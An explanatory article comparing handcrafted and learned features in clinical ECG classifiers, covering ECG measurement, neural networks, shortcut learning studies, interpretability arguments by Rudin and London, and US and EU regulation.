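# Verifiable features in clinical ECG classifiers: handcrafted and learned features compared

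## How an ECG becomes a set of measurements and then a diagnosis

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin, usually for ten seconds. It is inexpensive and painless, and doctors order it to investigate chest pain, fainting and palpitations, and to monitor patients taking drugs that affect the heart. Many ECG machines contain software that measures the trace and prints a provisional interpretation almost immediately.

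An ECG classifier is a program that turns an ECG recording into a diagnosis or a risk estimate. Some classifiers use handcrafted features, which are quantities that people defined by a formula, such as the width of a wave in milliseconds. Others use learned features, which are numbers that a neural network computes internally in a way it learned from data. People who build and use these programs disagree about whether a clinical decision must be traceable to features that a clinician can check on the ECG.

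### Waves, leads and intervals

A heart muscle cell at rest has a voltage across its membrane. When the cell fires, the voltage changes abruptly (depolarization) and the cell contracts; the resting voltage then returns (repolarization). These changes spread through the heart in a regular order and produce the waves of the ECG. The small P wave appears as the atria, the upper chambers, depolarize. The tall, narrow QRS complex appears as the much heavier ventricles depolarize, and the broad T wave follows as they repolarize. Within the QRS complex, Q is an initial downward deflection, R is the first upward one, and S is the downward one after R. Some patients have a second upward deflection, which cardiologists write as R′.

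Each of the twelve leads of a standard ECG is a voltage difference between two points on the body, or between one point and an average of several. Ten electrodes are enough to record all twelve leads. The limb leads (I, II, III, aVR, aVL and aVF) measure the heart's electrical activity in a vertical plane, and the chest leads (V1 to V6) measure it in a horizontal one. Depolarization produces an upward deflection when it travels towards the positive end of a lead and a downward one when it travels away, so a single beat has a different shape in each lead. These differences help locate a problem, since leads II, III and aVF, for example, face the lower surface of the heart.

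Clinicians read the timing of a beat from four intervals.

| Interval | Where it runs | What it reflects | Usual limits in adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| PR | Start of P wave to start of QRS complex | Conduction from atria to ventricles | 120 to 200 ms |
| QRS | Start to end of QRS complex | Spread of the impulse through the ventricles | Up to 110 ms |
| QT | Start of QRS complex to end of T wave | Depolarization and recovery of the ventricles | After correction for heart rate: above 390 ms, and below 450 ms (men) or 460 ms (women) |
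| RR | One R peak to the next | One full heartbeat | 0.6 to 1.0 s (100 to 60 beats per minute) |

Committees set these limits by convention, using population data. The QRS limit comes from Surawicz, Childers and colleagues in *AHA/ACCF/HRS Recommendations for the Standardization and Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram*, a 2009 standard from three American cardiology bodies. They cite a group of 725 normal men whose QRS durations ranged from 74 to 114 ms and averaged 95 ms. They expected that the figures might soon need revision.

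The QT interval needs an extra step, because it shortens as the heart speeds up. A long QT matters a great deal, since it goes with a risk of potentially lethal rhythms, so clinicians want a value that they can compare across heart rates. Bazett's formula supplies one:

QTc = QT / √RR, with RR in seconds.

The result estimates what the heart's QT would be at 60 beats per minute, where RR is 1 second and the formula leaves QT unchanged. For example, if QT is 400 ms and RR is 0.8 s (75 beats per minute), QTc is 400 divided by the square root of 0.8, or about 447 ms, which is just within the limit for a man. At 80 beats per minute, the same QT gives a QTc of about 462 ms, which is prolonged for either sex.

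Henry Bazett derived the formula in 1920 from a plot of measurements in 39 young people. The corrected value still rises with heart rate (a correlation of 0.32), so a fast heart can appear to have a long QT when it does not, as Rautaharju, Surawicz and Gettes point out in the companion part of the 2009 standard, *AHA/ACCF/HRS Recommendations for the Standardization and Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram*. Fridericia's formula, also from 1920, uses the cube root of RR and errs in the other direction; it would give 431 ms in the worked example. Two people can therefore agree on a QTc to the millisecond and both have a biased estimate. Rautaharju and colleagues advise replacing Bazett's formula with linear regression functions and stating on the report which method the software used.

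### The classical program

Computers have analyzed ECGs since the late 1950s. According to GE Healthcare's *Marquette 12SL ECG Analysis Program Physician's Guide* (2019), the company's 12SL program, which dates from 1980, was the first commercial program to analyze all twelve leads recorded at the same time over the full ten seconds. 12SL and its main academic counterpart, the University of Glasgow program, now run on millions of devices. Strodthoff, Mehari and colleagues (2023), in *PTB-XL+, a comprehensive electrocardiographic feature dataset*, report that both programs compute a median beat, measure features on it, and derive diagnostic statements from those features. Measuring the features is the feature stage, and deriving the diagnostic statements is the classifier stage.

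Before computing the median beat, the machine samples each lead, typically 500 times a second, so a ten-second, 12-lead recording becomes about 60,000 numbers. Filters then remove the slow drift caused by breathing and the fast noise from muscles and power lines, but they must leave the waves intact. Kligfield, Gettes and colleagues (2007) warn in *Recommendations for the standardization and interpretation of the electrocardiogram* that a filter that cuts everything above 40 Hz, which some users choose for a cleaner trace, invalidates any amplitude the software uses for diagnosis.

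To build the median beat, the software finds every beat, excludes those that began in an abnormal place in the heart, aligns the rest and takes the median voltage at each instant. Suppose five aligned beats read 0.98, 1.01, 1.00, 1.40 and 0.99 mV at some instant, because a muscle twitched during the fourth. The median is 1.00 mV, while the mean would be 1.08 mV. Kligfield and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which programs that measured an averaged beat gave significantly less variable results than programs that measured every beat or a single selected beat. The median also removes real changes from one beat to the next, so heart rate and other rhythm features come from the full recording.

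Measurement starts with fiducial points, the instants at which waves begin, peak and end. One method that Kligfield and colleagues describe adds up how much the voltage changes from one sample to the next in three leads:

|Δx| + |Δy| + |Δz|

The sum is near zero where the trace is flat and jumps when the ventricles start to depolarize, so the jump marks the start of the QRS complex. Using several leads at once matters because a wave can look flat in one lead after it has begun in another. The "global" interval runs from the earliest start to the latest end across leads, and it is longer than the same interval in any single lead. Manufacturers use different methods to find these start and end points, which affects how closely their measurements agree.

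The software also needs a rule for what counts as a wave. *12SL Wave Measurement*, a page from a device manual, describes one. The program finds the points where the signal crosses the baseline within each complex, and it labels the stretch between two crossings as a wave only if its area is at least 160 microvolt-milliseconds. A rectangle 20 microvolts high and 8 ms wide would just qualify. The amplitudes and durations of the labeled waves go into a table called the measurement matrix. Some entries are morphological features, which describe shape and size, and others are temporal features, which describe intervals and rhythm.

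The open-source package ECGDeli works in a different order. It locates the fiducial points along the whole recording and measures each beat separately. The dataset of Strodthoff and colleagues contains the median and spread of those values, which preserves some information about how much a feature varies within one patient.

Diagnostic rules then operate on the table. Right bundle-branch block makes a good example. The right bundle branch is a strand of fast-conducting fibres that serves the right ventricle; if it fails, the impulse has to reach that ventricle through ordinary muscle, late and slowly. Surawicz and colleagues require three findings in an adult:

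- a QRS duration of at least 120 ms;
- a second upward deflection (R′) in lead V1 or V2, usually wider than the first;
- in leads I and V6, an S wave that lasts longer than the R wave, or longer than 40 ms.

A further criterion covers patients whose V1 shows a single dominant R wave. If the table lists a QRS of 134 ms, an R′ in V1 and S waves of 52 ms in leads I and V6, the rule returns complete right bundle-branch block. A cardiologist who doubts the diagnosis can check each of the three findings on the trace with calipers. If the QRS is actually 116 ms and the other two findings are correct, the diagnosis changes to incomplete right bundle-branch block, whose range is 110 to 120 ms. Traceability is this ability to follow a decision back through the classifier and its features to the signal.

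Strodthoff and colleagues note that GE publishes the decision rules for its 12SL program, but the code that extracts the features is closed. An outsider can check how the program gets from the table of measurements to a diagnosis, and can measure the trace independently, but cannot see how the software placed its fiducial points.

Handcrafted features can feed either handcrafted rules or a statistical model that an algorithm fits to labelled examples. *Comparison of two artificial intelligence-augmented ECG approaches* (Kashou, May and Noseworthy, 2023) describes models of the second kind for fast rhythms with a wide QRS complex, which may arise in the ventricles or above them. Experts devised the inputs, including the "percent monophasic time-voltage area", and a machine-learning algorithm learned how to combine them. Older programs can also include learned models. Since 2011, 12SL has had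 a tool for acute coronary syndromes that uses a neural network.

A physician has to review any classifier's output, partly because, as GE Healthcare points out, a heart attack does not always show on an ECG. In a study of 391,208 patients with a heart attack, the first ECG in the emergency department was normal in 30,759, or about 8%. Even perfect measurements of those normal ECGs would not have revealed the heart attacks.

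### How a network forms its own features

A convolutional neural network takes the ECG samples directly as input, without anyone first marking where the P wave starts. For a ten-second recording at 500 samples per second, the input is a grid with 12 rows, one for each lead, and 5,000 columns, one for each instant.

The basic component is a filter, a small grid of weights, perhaps 12 rows by 15 columns, that slides along the recording. At each position *t* the network multiplies every weight by the sample beneath it, adds the products and a constant, and replaces a negative total with zero:

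h(t) = max(0, b + Σ w(l,k) · x(l, t+k))

Here x is the voltage, w is the weight, b is the constant, and the sum runs over the leads *l* and the columns *k* of the filter. If the weights form a steep upward slope, h(t) is large wherever the trace climbs steeply. A layer contains many filters, each of which produces a new trace, and the next layer applies filters to those traces. Layers usually also reduce the number of time points. As a result, a number in the first layer depends on 30 ms of the recording, while a number deep in the network depends on a long stretch, possibly several beats.

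After the last of these layers, a pooling step reduces each remaining trace to a single number, such as its average over time. These numbers, often a few hundred, form the vector of learned features. For each diagnosis, an output layer computes a weighted sum s of these features and converts it to a score between 0 and 1 with the function 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). In this respect, the output layer resembles an ordinary statistical model with the learned features as its inputs.

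All the weights start at random values. During training, an algorithm repeatedly compares the scores with doctors' labels on a large set of ECGs and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The final weights define each feature. A feature may match something a cardiologist would recognize, a mixture of several such things, or none of them. It may also be a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but isn't evidence of the disease, such as an artifact of the recording device.

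This approach needs many examples. In *Automatic Diagnosis of Short-Duration 12-Lead ECG using a Deep Convolutional Network*, Ribeiro, Ribeiro and colleagues (2018) used more than 2 million ECGs from a Brazilian telehealth network to train a neural network with nine convolutional layers to recognize six abnormalities. It outperformed doctors in the fourth year of their cardiology residency. *Diagnosing Cardiac Abnormalities from 12-Lead Electrocardiograms Using Enhanced Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) described a hybrid classifier for eight abnormalities. It passes the signal through 16 residual blocks, which are groups of layers that add their input to their output so that a deep stack remains trainable. After pooling, it appends the QRS width, the PR interval and the standard deviation of the signal to the learned features, and a single output layer weighs them all.

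### Scores and how to grade them

A classifier's score becomes a yes or no only when someone sets a threshold. Alkan, Sivangi and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, define the basic measures that depend on this threshold. Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients whom the classifier flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it does not flag. Precision is the share of flagged patients who have the disease.

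Studies of ECG classifiers mostly report three summary measures of performance. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect. The area under the precision-recall curve summarizes precision across all levels of sensitivity, and it drops sharply when false alarms outnumber true cases, as they easily do with a rare disease. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity at one chosen threshold. If 10 patients in 1,000 have a disease, a classifier that labels every patient negative is right 99% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 50%.

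None of these figures depends on what the features mean. A classifier can reach a high AUROC with features that nobody can describe, and textbook features don't guarantee one.

### What it takes for a feature to be checkable

Features that people can make sense of are usually called "interpretable", but the term is too broad. Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022), in *The Need for Interpretable Features*, reviewed 106 papers that use the phrase "interpretable features" or an equivalent. In 49 of them the researchers proposed a method for producing such features, but only 18 included any concrete definition of one. For ECGs, it helps to distinguish four properties: whether a feature has a name, whether someone else can measure it again, whether it has a physiological meaning, and whether the model uses it.

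Naming an ECG feature does not make it verifiable. Cardiologists speak of a "peaked" T wave, and Rautaharju and colleagues accept the word as a description, but two readers may disagree about whether a given wave is peaked. Rautaharju and colleagues propose numerical ranges for other terms. In certain leads, a T wave counts as inverted when its amplitude is between −0.1 and −0.5 mV, and as deep negative when it is between −0.5 and −1.0 mV. A second person or program can repeat these measurements and check whether the results match.

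A measurable feature does not necessarily have physiological meaning. QT dispersion is the difference between the longest and shortest QT intervals among the leads, and anyone with the twelve values can compute it. Researchers hoped it showed how unevenly different regions of the heart recover, and by November 2006, 670 publications had the phrase in their titles. But Rautaharju and colleagues recommended leaving it out of routine reports because nobody had adequately shown that it reflects these regional differences.

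The fourth property depends on the model, so it has to be established by examining the model. In the 2019 hybrid network, the QRS width enters the output layer alongside the learned features. This does not show that it influenced a particular diagnosis, because training may have given it a weight close to zero, or the learned features may already carry the same information. The bundle-branch rule cannot fire without the QRS duration, so the duration must have influenced any diagnosis the rule produces.

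The model certainly computes with its learned features, but they have no names. Anyone with a copy of the network can reproduce their values exactly, but this only repeats the same calculation. Learned features have no definition apart from the weights, so a second method can't measure the same thing. A verifiable feature, by contrast, has a stated meaning and a value that a second person or program can measure again on the same trace. Separate evidence is needed to show that a feature has physiological meaning or that the model uses it. Some learned features may well have physiological meaning, and Strodthoff and colleagues offer their table of handcrafted measurements partly so that researchers can test how far deep networks align with them.

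Experience outside cardiology supports keeping the properties separate. Zytek and colleagues worked with child welfare screeners who received risk scores from a simple linear model with over 400 handcrafted features, all in plain English. The features still caused most of the confusion and distrust. Some were worded like "role of child is sibling is FALSE", and others seemed unrelated to the risk. In a hospital project, the same team found that clinicians understood some features that aggregated a signal less well than the signal itself. Vatiwutipong, Keeratisiwakul and colleagues (2026) also list traceability to the original data separately from readability in *xMICD*, a method for representing diagnosis codes.

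An interpretable model is one whose calculation a person can follow, such as the bundle-branch rule or a short weighted sum of intervals, and that calculation is itself the reason for the diagnosis. A post hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after training. For ECG networks it is often an attribution map, which colours each point of the trace by its supposed influence on the output. The map is a claim about how the network works, so it can be wrong even when the diagnosis is right.

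Zytek and colleagues write that "models are only as interpretable as their features," and this applies even when the classifier stage is simple. The output layer of a convolutional network is a weighted sum, so a person could print every weight and check the arithmetic by hand, but the inputs would still be a few hundred unnamed numbers.

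## The case for decisions that rest on checkable measurements

People who want every clinical decision to be traceable to verifiable features can argue for it as follows:

1. A classifier can do well in tests by relying on a shortcut.
2. The clinician who acts on a classifier's output has to answer for the decision.
3. People can correct an error only if they can find its source.
4. Patients and regulators may ask for the reasons behind a decision, and they should get the real ones.
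5. Catching shortcuts, answering for decisions, correcting errors and giving real reasons all require that a person can follow each decision back to features that someone else can measure again.
6. Therefore, decision support in medicine should rest on verifiable features.

The argument raises empirical questions about whether classifiers use shortcuts and whether people need verifiable features to find faults. It also raises ethical questions about whether the clinician should carry the responsibility and whether patients have a right to reasons, although the law settles part of both. The argument depends most on premise 5. Someone can accept the first four premises and propose another way to satisfy them, such as testing the classifier on new patients or examining the network with separate software. Others reply that outcomes matter more than reasons.

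The premise about responsibility rests on the idea that it is unfair to blame people for errors they had no means of detecting. A doctor who is about to stop a drug because software reports a QTc of 510 ms can measure the interval again, and may find that the software placed the end of the T wave too late. If the software had produced a risk score of 0.9 from learned features, the doctor could agree or disagree with it but would have no measurement to repeat.

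Doctors act on numbers that they cannot derive themselves, such as a potassium level from a laboratory analyzer. They can verify that level without knowing the chemistry, because potassium has a meaning that doesn't depend on the analyzer and a second laboratory can measure it again. A learned feature has no meaning independent of its model, although another test may confirm or refute the final diagnosis. Alkan and colleagues hold that health professionals must understand the reasoning behind a recommendation, which is a stricter requirement than the premise that they must have the means to check it.

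### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018; journal version 2019), makes the best-known argument of this kind. Rudin calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for any human to comprehend or if it is proprietary. By this definition, deep networks tend to be black boxes because they are too complicated, and the measurement code in GE's 12SL program is one because it is proprietary.

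Rudin mainly objects to keeping a black box and adding a second model to explain it. The explanation cannot match the original perfectly, because if it did, the original would be unnecessary. If the two agree 90% of the time, the explanation is wrong in one case out of ten, and the user doesn't know which.

An explanation can also match a model's outputs but give the wrong reasons for them. Rudin gives the example of a model that uses age and criminal history to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Both inputs are correlated with race in her data, so an explanation based on race could match the predictions fairly well even though the model never uses race. ECG measurements are correlated too. A wider QRS complex usually lengthens the QT interval, so an explanation might cite one when the network had responded to the other.

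She also calls it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate. Her claim is strongest for structured data with meaningful features, where simple and complex classifiers often perform about equally well. In a project to predict failures of New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came when the team interpreted the results, found problems in the data and reprocessed them. For images, she claims only that developers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy.

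A raw ECG is closer to an image than to a table. Rudin's claim applies to the classifier stage once software has turned the ECG into a table of intervals and amplitudes, but it doesn't show that the table keeps everything useful in the signal.

Rudin also argues that it is hard to combine a black-box score with information the software doesn't have. COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending, leaves out the seriousness of the current crime. Judges have to add it themselves, and Rudin suspects that many don't know this. Similarly, if a patient started a QT-prolonging drug yesterday, a doctor who doesn't know whether a risk score already reflects the longer QT may count it twice or not at all. Rudin adds that companies profit from black boxes without necessarily being responsible for the quality of individual predictions, which she calls a "conflict of responsibility".

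COMPAS also illustrates a weakness of readable inputs. It uses more than 130 factors, which people enter by hand. If they get 1% of the entries wrong, the chance of at least one error on a form is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. Software that measures an ECG makes no typing errors, but it can still measure a feature badly, and this is more likely to happen at least once when the list of features is long.

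Rudin proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. She grants that some fields might need a black box, but says she has not yet come across such a field.

Rudin's position is more permissive than the six-step argument in two respects. First, the mandate no longer applies once a developer shows that a network performs better. Second, she counts several kinds of model as interpretable, including models that base their output on similar past cases. A program that diagnosed a patient by citing earlier ECGs that look the same might satisfy her even if it contained no named measurements.

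### Shortcuts and device effects in ECG data

Shortcuts in medical imaging include hospital-specific markers, differences in image resolution and patient characteristics that happen to correlate with the disease, according to *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026). Equivalents in ECGs include power-line interference and filter settings.

Varam, Aminosharieh Najafi and Atienza (2026), in *Mixed Signals*, planted such shortcuts in training data. They trained networks with about 940,000 weights on PTB-XL, a public collection of 21,799 clinical ECGs. They added a recording artifact to 98% of the training ECGs with a heart attack and to 2% of the others. The artifact was mains hum for one network, a calibration pulse at the start of the recording for another, and a filter that removes detail above about 20 Hz for a third. They then tested each network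 on ECGs with the artifact added to a random half.

The artifact alone flipped between 75% and 91% of the heart attack calls, and the AUROC for heart attack was only 0.67 to 0.69. These figures show how completely a shortcut can determine a network's output, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens, because a real hospital would rarely have a 98-to-2 split and the researchers kept only networks that the shortcut clearly harmed.

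Handcrafted features might not have prevented the failure. A filter like the third one flattens sharp peaks and so lowers the measured height of the R wave. A statistical model fitted to amplitudes could therefore learn that a low R wave indicates a heart attack. Every amplitude in its table would be correct for the filtered trace, and a second program would get the same values. But with the table, a cardiologist could see how heavily the model weighs R-wave height and ask why.

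The best evidence of a device effect that arose in ordinary practice comes from *PhysioTRACE* (Mussabayeva, Aimoldin and colleagues, 2026), which used 8,888 PTB-XL recordings from the two most common ECG machines at one site. On one machine 82% of the ECGs were normal, and on the other 29%, so a classifier that recognized the machine could often predict from that alone whether an ECG was normal.

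The team tested two ECG foundation models, large networks trained on many ECGs for general use and then adapted to particular tasks. They kept both networks fixed and fitted two output layers to each, one on the original data and one on data reweighted to remove the link between machine and diagnosis. They then reweighted the held-out ECGs to preserve, remove or reverse that link. The AUROC for telling normal from abnormal ECGs changed as follows.

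| Network | Data for the output layer | Link preserved | Link removed | Link reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECGFounder | As they were | 0.943 | 0.910 | 0.878 |
| ECGFounder | Link removed | 0.936 | 0.914 | 0.895 |
| CLEF-Small | As they were | 0.903 | 0.845 | 0.790 |
| CLEF-Small | Link removed | 0.884 | 0.856 | 0.831 |

The values in all four rows fall from left to right, so only the extra fall in the layers fitted to the original data indicates reliance on the link between machine and diagnosis. This extra fall is about 0.023 for ECGFounder and 0.060 for CLEF-Small. When the researchers repeated the ECGFounder test on two machines with almost no link to diagnosis, the extra fall was 0.00007, so the reweighting itself does not produce the effect.

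The extra fall cannot be attributed to the hardware alone, because the two machines were used at partly different times and for different kinds of patients. A model given only the patient's age, sex and the year of the recording had an extra fall of 0.061, as large as CLEF-Small's. Among ECGs from the 1990s, ECGFounder's extra fall shrank to 0.014, and among those validated by a human it was 0.002, below the team's threshold of 0.01 for a meaningful fall.

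The age, sex and year model picked up the shortcut even though anyone can check all three of its inputs. But a reviewer would notice "year of recording" among them and could remove it, whereas nobody could spot it by reading the several hundred unnamed features of a foundation model.

Other datasets show no such problem. Nyström, Björkelund and colleagues (2025), in *Transfer learning for predicting acute myocardial infarction using electrocardiograms*, tried to predict heart attacks in emergency patients at eight Swedish hospitals from facts about the ECG machine, including its location and software version. The AUROC was 0.495, no better than chance, which suggests that recognizing the machine would have done little to improve a network's predictions there. *Generalizability of electrocardiographic artificial intelligence* describes models developed on recordings from one vendor's system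 and successfully validated on another's. However, Lobodzinski and Piotrowicz (2026), in *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence*, cite work in which foundation models needed standardized preprocessing to avoid "catastrophic performance drops" at sites with different machines. The first premise is therefore true as worded, since classifiers can rely on shortcuts, but researchers need to test each classifier on its own data to find out whether it does.

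### Whether people can find the source of an error

Correcting a fault plausibly requires finding its source, but verifiable features are not the only way to find it. In another part of their experiment, Varam and colleagues gave the faulty networks to large language models. They told the models that the network performed worse at a second hospital and that relying on anything that didn't come from the heart was a defect, but they didn't mention the artifact. Claude Opus 5.5 and GLM-5.3 correctly named the cause in all three cases, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did so in two. When the researchers gave the models a sound network that did worse only because the patients were sicker, none of them reported an artifact.

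The language models then edited the weights. After Opus's edits, the artifact flipped at most 2% of heart attack calls, and the AUROC rose to between 0.84 and 0.86. Conventional retraining did slightly better, but only with methods an engineer would choose after learning the cause. Each language model had one attempt per case, so the success rate is uncertain. Even so, the result contradicts the claim that faults in a network can't be found because its features have no names.

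Mussabayeva and colleagues also had partial success without naming any features. They found one direction in ECGFounder's features that correlated with the machine, and removing it eliminated 91% of the extra fall while lowering AUROC by 0.004. The same procedure lowered CLEF-Small's AUROC by 0.039, because the direction in that model also carried information about the diagnosis. This exceeded their preset limit of 0.01, so they rejected the repair.

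Both teams were looking for a fault that affects many patients, and they had hundreds or thousands of recordings to work with. The language models, for example, had 500 labelled ECGs from the second hospital. But a doctor who doubts one result has only that patient's recording, and perhaps a second one.

*Temporal Variability and Influence of Measurement Conditions* describes a commercial ECG machine that uses AI to sort people into four classes of risk for atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm of the upper chambers. Within 4 minutes, repeated results agreed fairly well, with a weighted kappa of 0.72 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Over 15 minutes, kappa was 0.47, and 13% of participants moved by two or more classes. Moving the chest electrodes up or down made such jumps more common. A doctor can't tell from two risk classes alone what changed between recordings. Misplaced electrodes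 disturb handcrafted measurements too, but a doctor can compare two tables of them and see which values changed.

The third premise therefore supports verifiable features mainly where someone has to correct a single decision. Developers can sometimes correct faults in a model as a whole without them, by testing it on a large scale and analysing the network.

### What US law requires

US law contains a test that sounds much like a demand for traceability. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, interprets the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). FDA issued this version on January 29, replacing one from January 6. To qualify, software has to meet four criteria, which the law firms Cooley and Covington set out in *Automation Bias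 and Clinical Practice* (2026) and *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026):

1. It must not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory diagnostic device, or "a pattern or signal from a signal acquisition system".
2. Its purpose must be to display, analyze or print medical information.
3. It must support or provide recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
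4. It must enable the professional to "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, so that the professional doesn't rely primarily on the software when deciding about an individual patient.

An ECG machine is a signal acquisition system under any ordinary reading of the term. A program that analyzes the trace therefore fails the first criterion, so it is a device even if it explains its reasons clearly enough to pass the "independently review" test. This applies both to a program that measures the QRS complex and to a neural network.

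The test could matter for software that never receives the ECG trace. According to an analysis in the National Law Review, the 2026 guidance distinguishes a signal or pattern from a single, discrete measurement. A program that used one QTc value and a list of the patient's drugs to suggest a change of prescription might pass the first criterion, and would then have to meet the fourth. A program that used hundreds of ECG measurements would have a weaker claim to pass the first, since the measurements together come close to describing the pattern. A second National Law Review article explains that, for software that reaches the fourth criterion, FDA also considers how urgent the decision is and how much the software automates.

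Even the fourth criterion is mostly about what information the developer provides. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, FDA recommends that the software or its labeling state the intended use, the patient population, the required inputs and, in plain language, how the developer built and validated the algorithm. A developer could provide all of this for a neural network, but a clinician might still be unable to review the basis for a particular recommendation. Verifiable features would help with that. Software that fails the test is still legal, but it remains subject to regulation as a device.

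### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act applies its main requirements to "high-risk" systems. An AI system that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it before sale. Device law generally requires this for software that informs a diagnosis, so most ECG classifiers are high-risk. Three articles of the Act, as adopted in 2024, concern understanding a system's output.

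| Article | Who benefits | What the Act requires |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | The organization using the system, such as a hospital | The system must be transparent enough for the hospital to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Instructions must cover its accuracy, limitations and foreseeable risks. |
| 14 | The people who oversee the system | The design must allow them to understand its limits, stay alert to over-reliance, interpret its output, and override or stop it. |
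| 86 | A person whom a decision affects | The organization that made the decision must explain the system's role in it and the main elements of the decision. |

Article 86 of the EU AI Act comes closest to giving patients a right to reasons, but it covers only the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring. Medical devices become high-risk through the product laws listed in Annex I. However, Annex III also includes systems for triaging emergency patients, so an ECG classifier whose maker intends it to decide who is seen first in an emergency department might come under both annexes. Its patients could then invoke Article 86 if the decision significantly affected them.

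Europe's data protection law offers little more. Its Article 22 covers decisions "based solely on automated processing", but a physician normally reviews an ECG diagnosis before acting on it. Rudin points out that even if the law includes a right to explanation, it requires an explanation rather than an interpretable model, and it is unclear whether the explanation must be faithful to the model.

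Articles 13 and 14 do not yet apply to ECG devices. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that came into force on July 27, 2026, postponed them, as the law firm Cooley reports in *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. High-risk obligations will now apply from December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from August 2, 2028 for systems under the product laws in Annex I, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*.

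Once they apply, these articles will create duties to inform users and keep people in control, but they do not specify which features a manufacturer must use. A manufacturer might try to comply with a neural network by publishing its error rates for different groups of patients and adding an attribution map to each result. A regulator could object that this doesn't make the output interpretable enough, but the Act doesn't specify verifiable features as the remedy. Rudin's mandate would be closer to a duty to use interpretable features, because it would forbid the network if an equally accurate interpretable model existed. Neither the US exemption nor these EU articles contain such a rule, so the case for one must rest on the ethical and empirical premises.

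## The case for learned features judged by their results

Opponents of a duty to use verifiable features would judge a classifier by what happens to patients when doctors use it. If trials confirm that a network finds serious disease that doctors would otherwise miss, these opponents think it would be wrong to withhold it on the grounds that nobody can name its features. They think careful testing protects patients better than repeatable measurements do.

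### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London made this argument in 2019, starting with a comparison to structural engineering. An engineer can explain why an arch will carry a load, because engineers know the relevant causes almost completely. People expect doctors to explain their advice in the same way, but medical knowledge of causes is patchy. For nearly a century, doctors prescribed aspirin for pain without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilize mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. In both cases they relied on the results they saw in patients.

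Treatments based on plausible explanations have also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations for breast cancer because they believed removing more tissue made recurrence less likely, but a series of clinical trials showed that this was false. London concludes that where people understand causes poorly, testing whether something works matters more than explaining why. A less accurate model leaves some patients undiagnosed and sends others for needless tests, so he calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" unless its supporters can show benefits that offset these harms.

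A well-known case seems to count against him. A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. Hospitals usually sent people with asthma straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. Using the scores to decide who could go home would have put these patients in danger. The computer scientist Rich Caruana and colleagues therefore preferred a less accurate model that let them see and change the weight given to asthma.

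London replies that the network correctly predicted who dies under existing care, which is the question its data could be used to answer, and that the mistake would be to use it for a different question. This is true, but somebody has to notice that the questions differ, and a visible weight for asthma makes the difference easy to notice. Testing the network on more patients from the same hospitals would only have confirmed that it was accurate.

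The comparison with drugs has limits too. A lithium tablet has the same chemical content in every hospital, and doctors can measure the level of lithium in a patient's blood. The input to an ECG network, however, changes with the machine, filter settings and electrode positions. A good trial result at one hospital is therefore weaker evidence that a network will work at another than it would be for a drug.

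*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) rejects the compromise of adding an explanation to each of a network's results. It surveys the available techniques and describes failures that could mislead a doctor deciding about an individual patient. For example, a heat map that highlights the T wave may make a wrong diagnosis look well founded. Another group of critics, quoted in HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros ‘not what they appear’*, says such explanations produce "ersatz understanding". Ghassemi and colleagues advise against making explainability a condition of clinical use. They recommend rigorous validation, both where the developers built the model and elsewhere, as a more direct route to the same goals.

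Rudin shares their distrust of post hoc explanations, but she would replace the black box with an interpretable model, while they would keep it and drop the explanations. The choice depends largely on whether an interpretable model can perform as well, so defenders of learned features rely on tasks for which cardiologists have no rules.

### Conditions that no ECG criterion covers

The main example is a low ejection fraction, which means that the left ventricle pumps out a smaller share of its blood than normal with each beat. Doctors measure ejection fraction with an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart. People can have a low ejection fraction for years without symptoms, and early treatment may help them, but scanning everyone would cost too much. No list of ECG findings defines a low ejection fraction the way three findings define right bundle-branch block.

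*Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* (Shaulian, Zeltser and Makaryus, 2026) describes a 2019 study in which Attia and colleagues trained a convolutional network to detect low ejection fraction from ECGs. They trained it on ECGs paired with echocardiograms from more than 44,000 patients and tested it on more than 52,000 others. The network detected an ejection fraction of 35% or less with an AUROC of 0.93, a sensitivity of 86.3% and a specificity of 85.7%. Because the labels came from the echocardiograms, not from people reading ECGs, the network could learn patterns that no reader had described.

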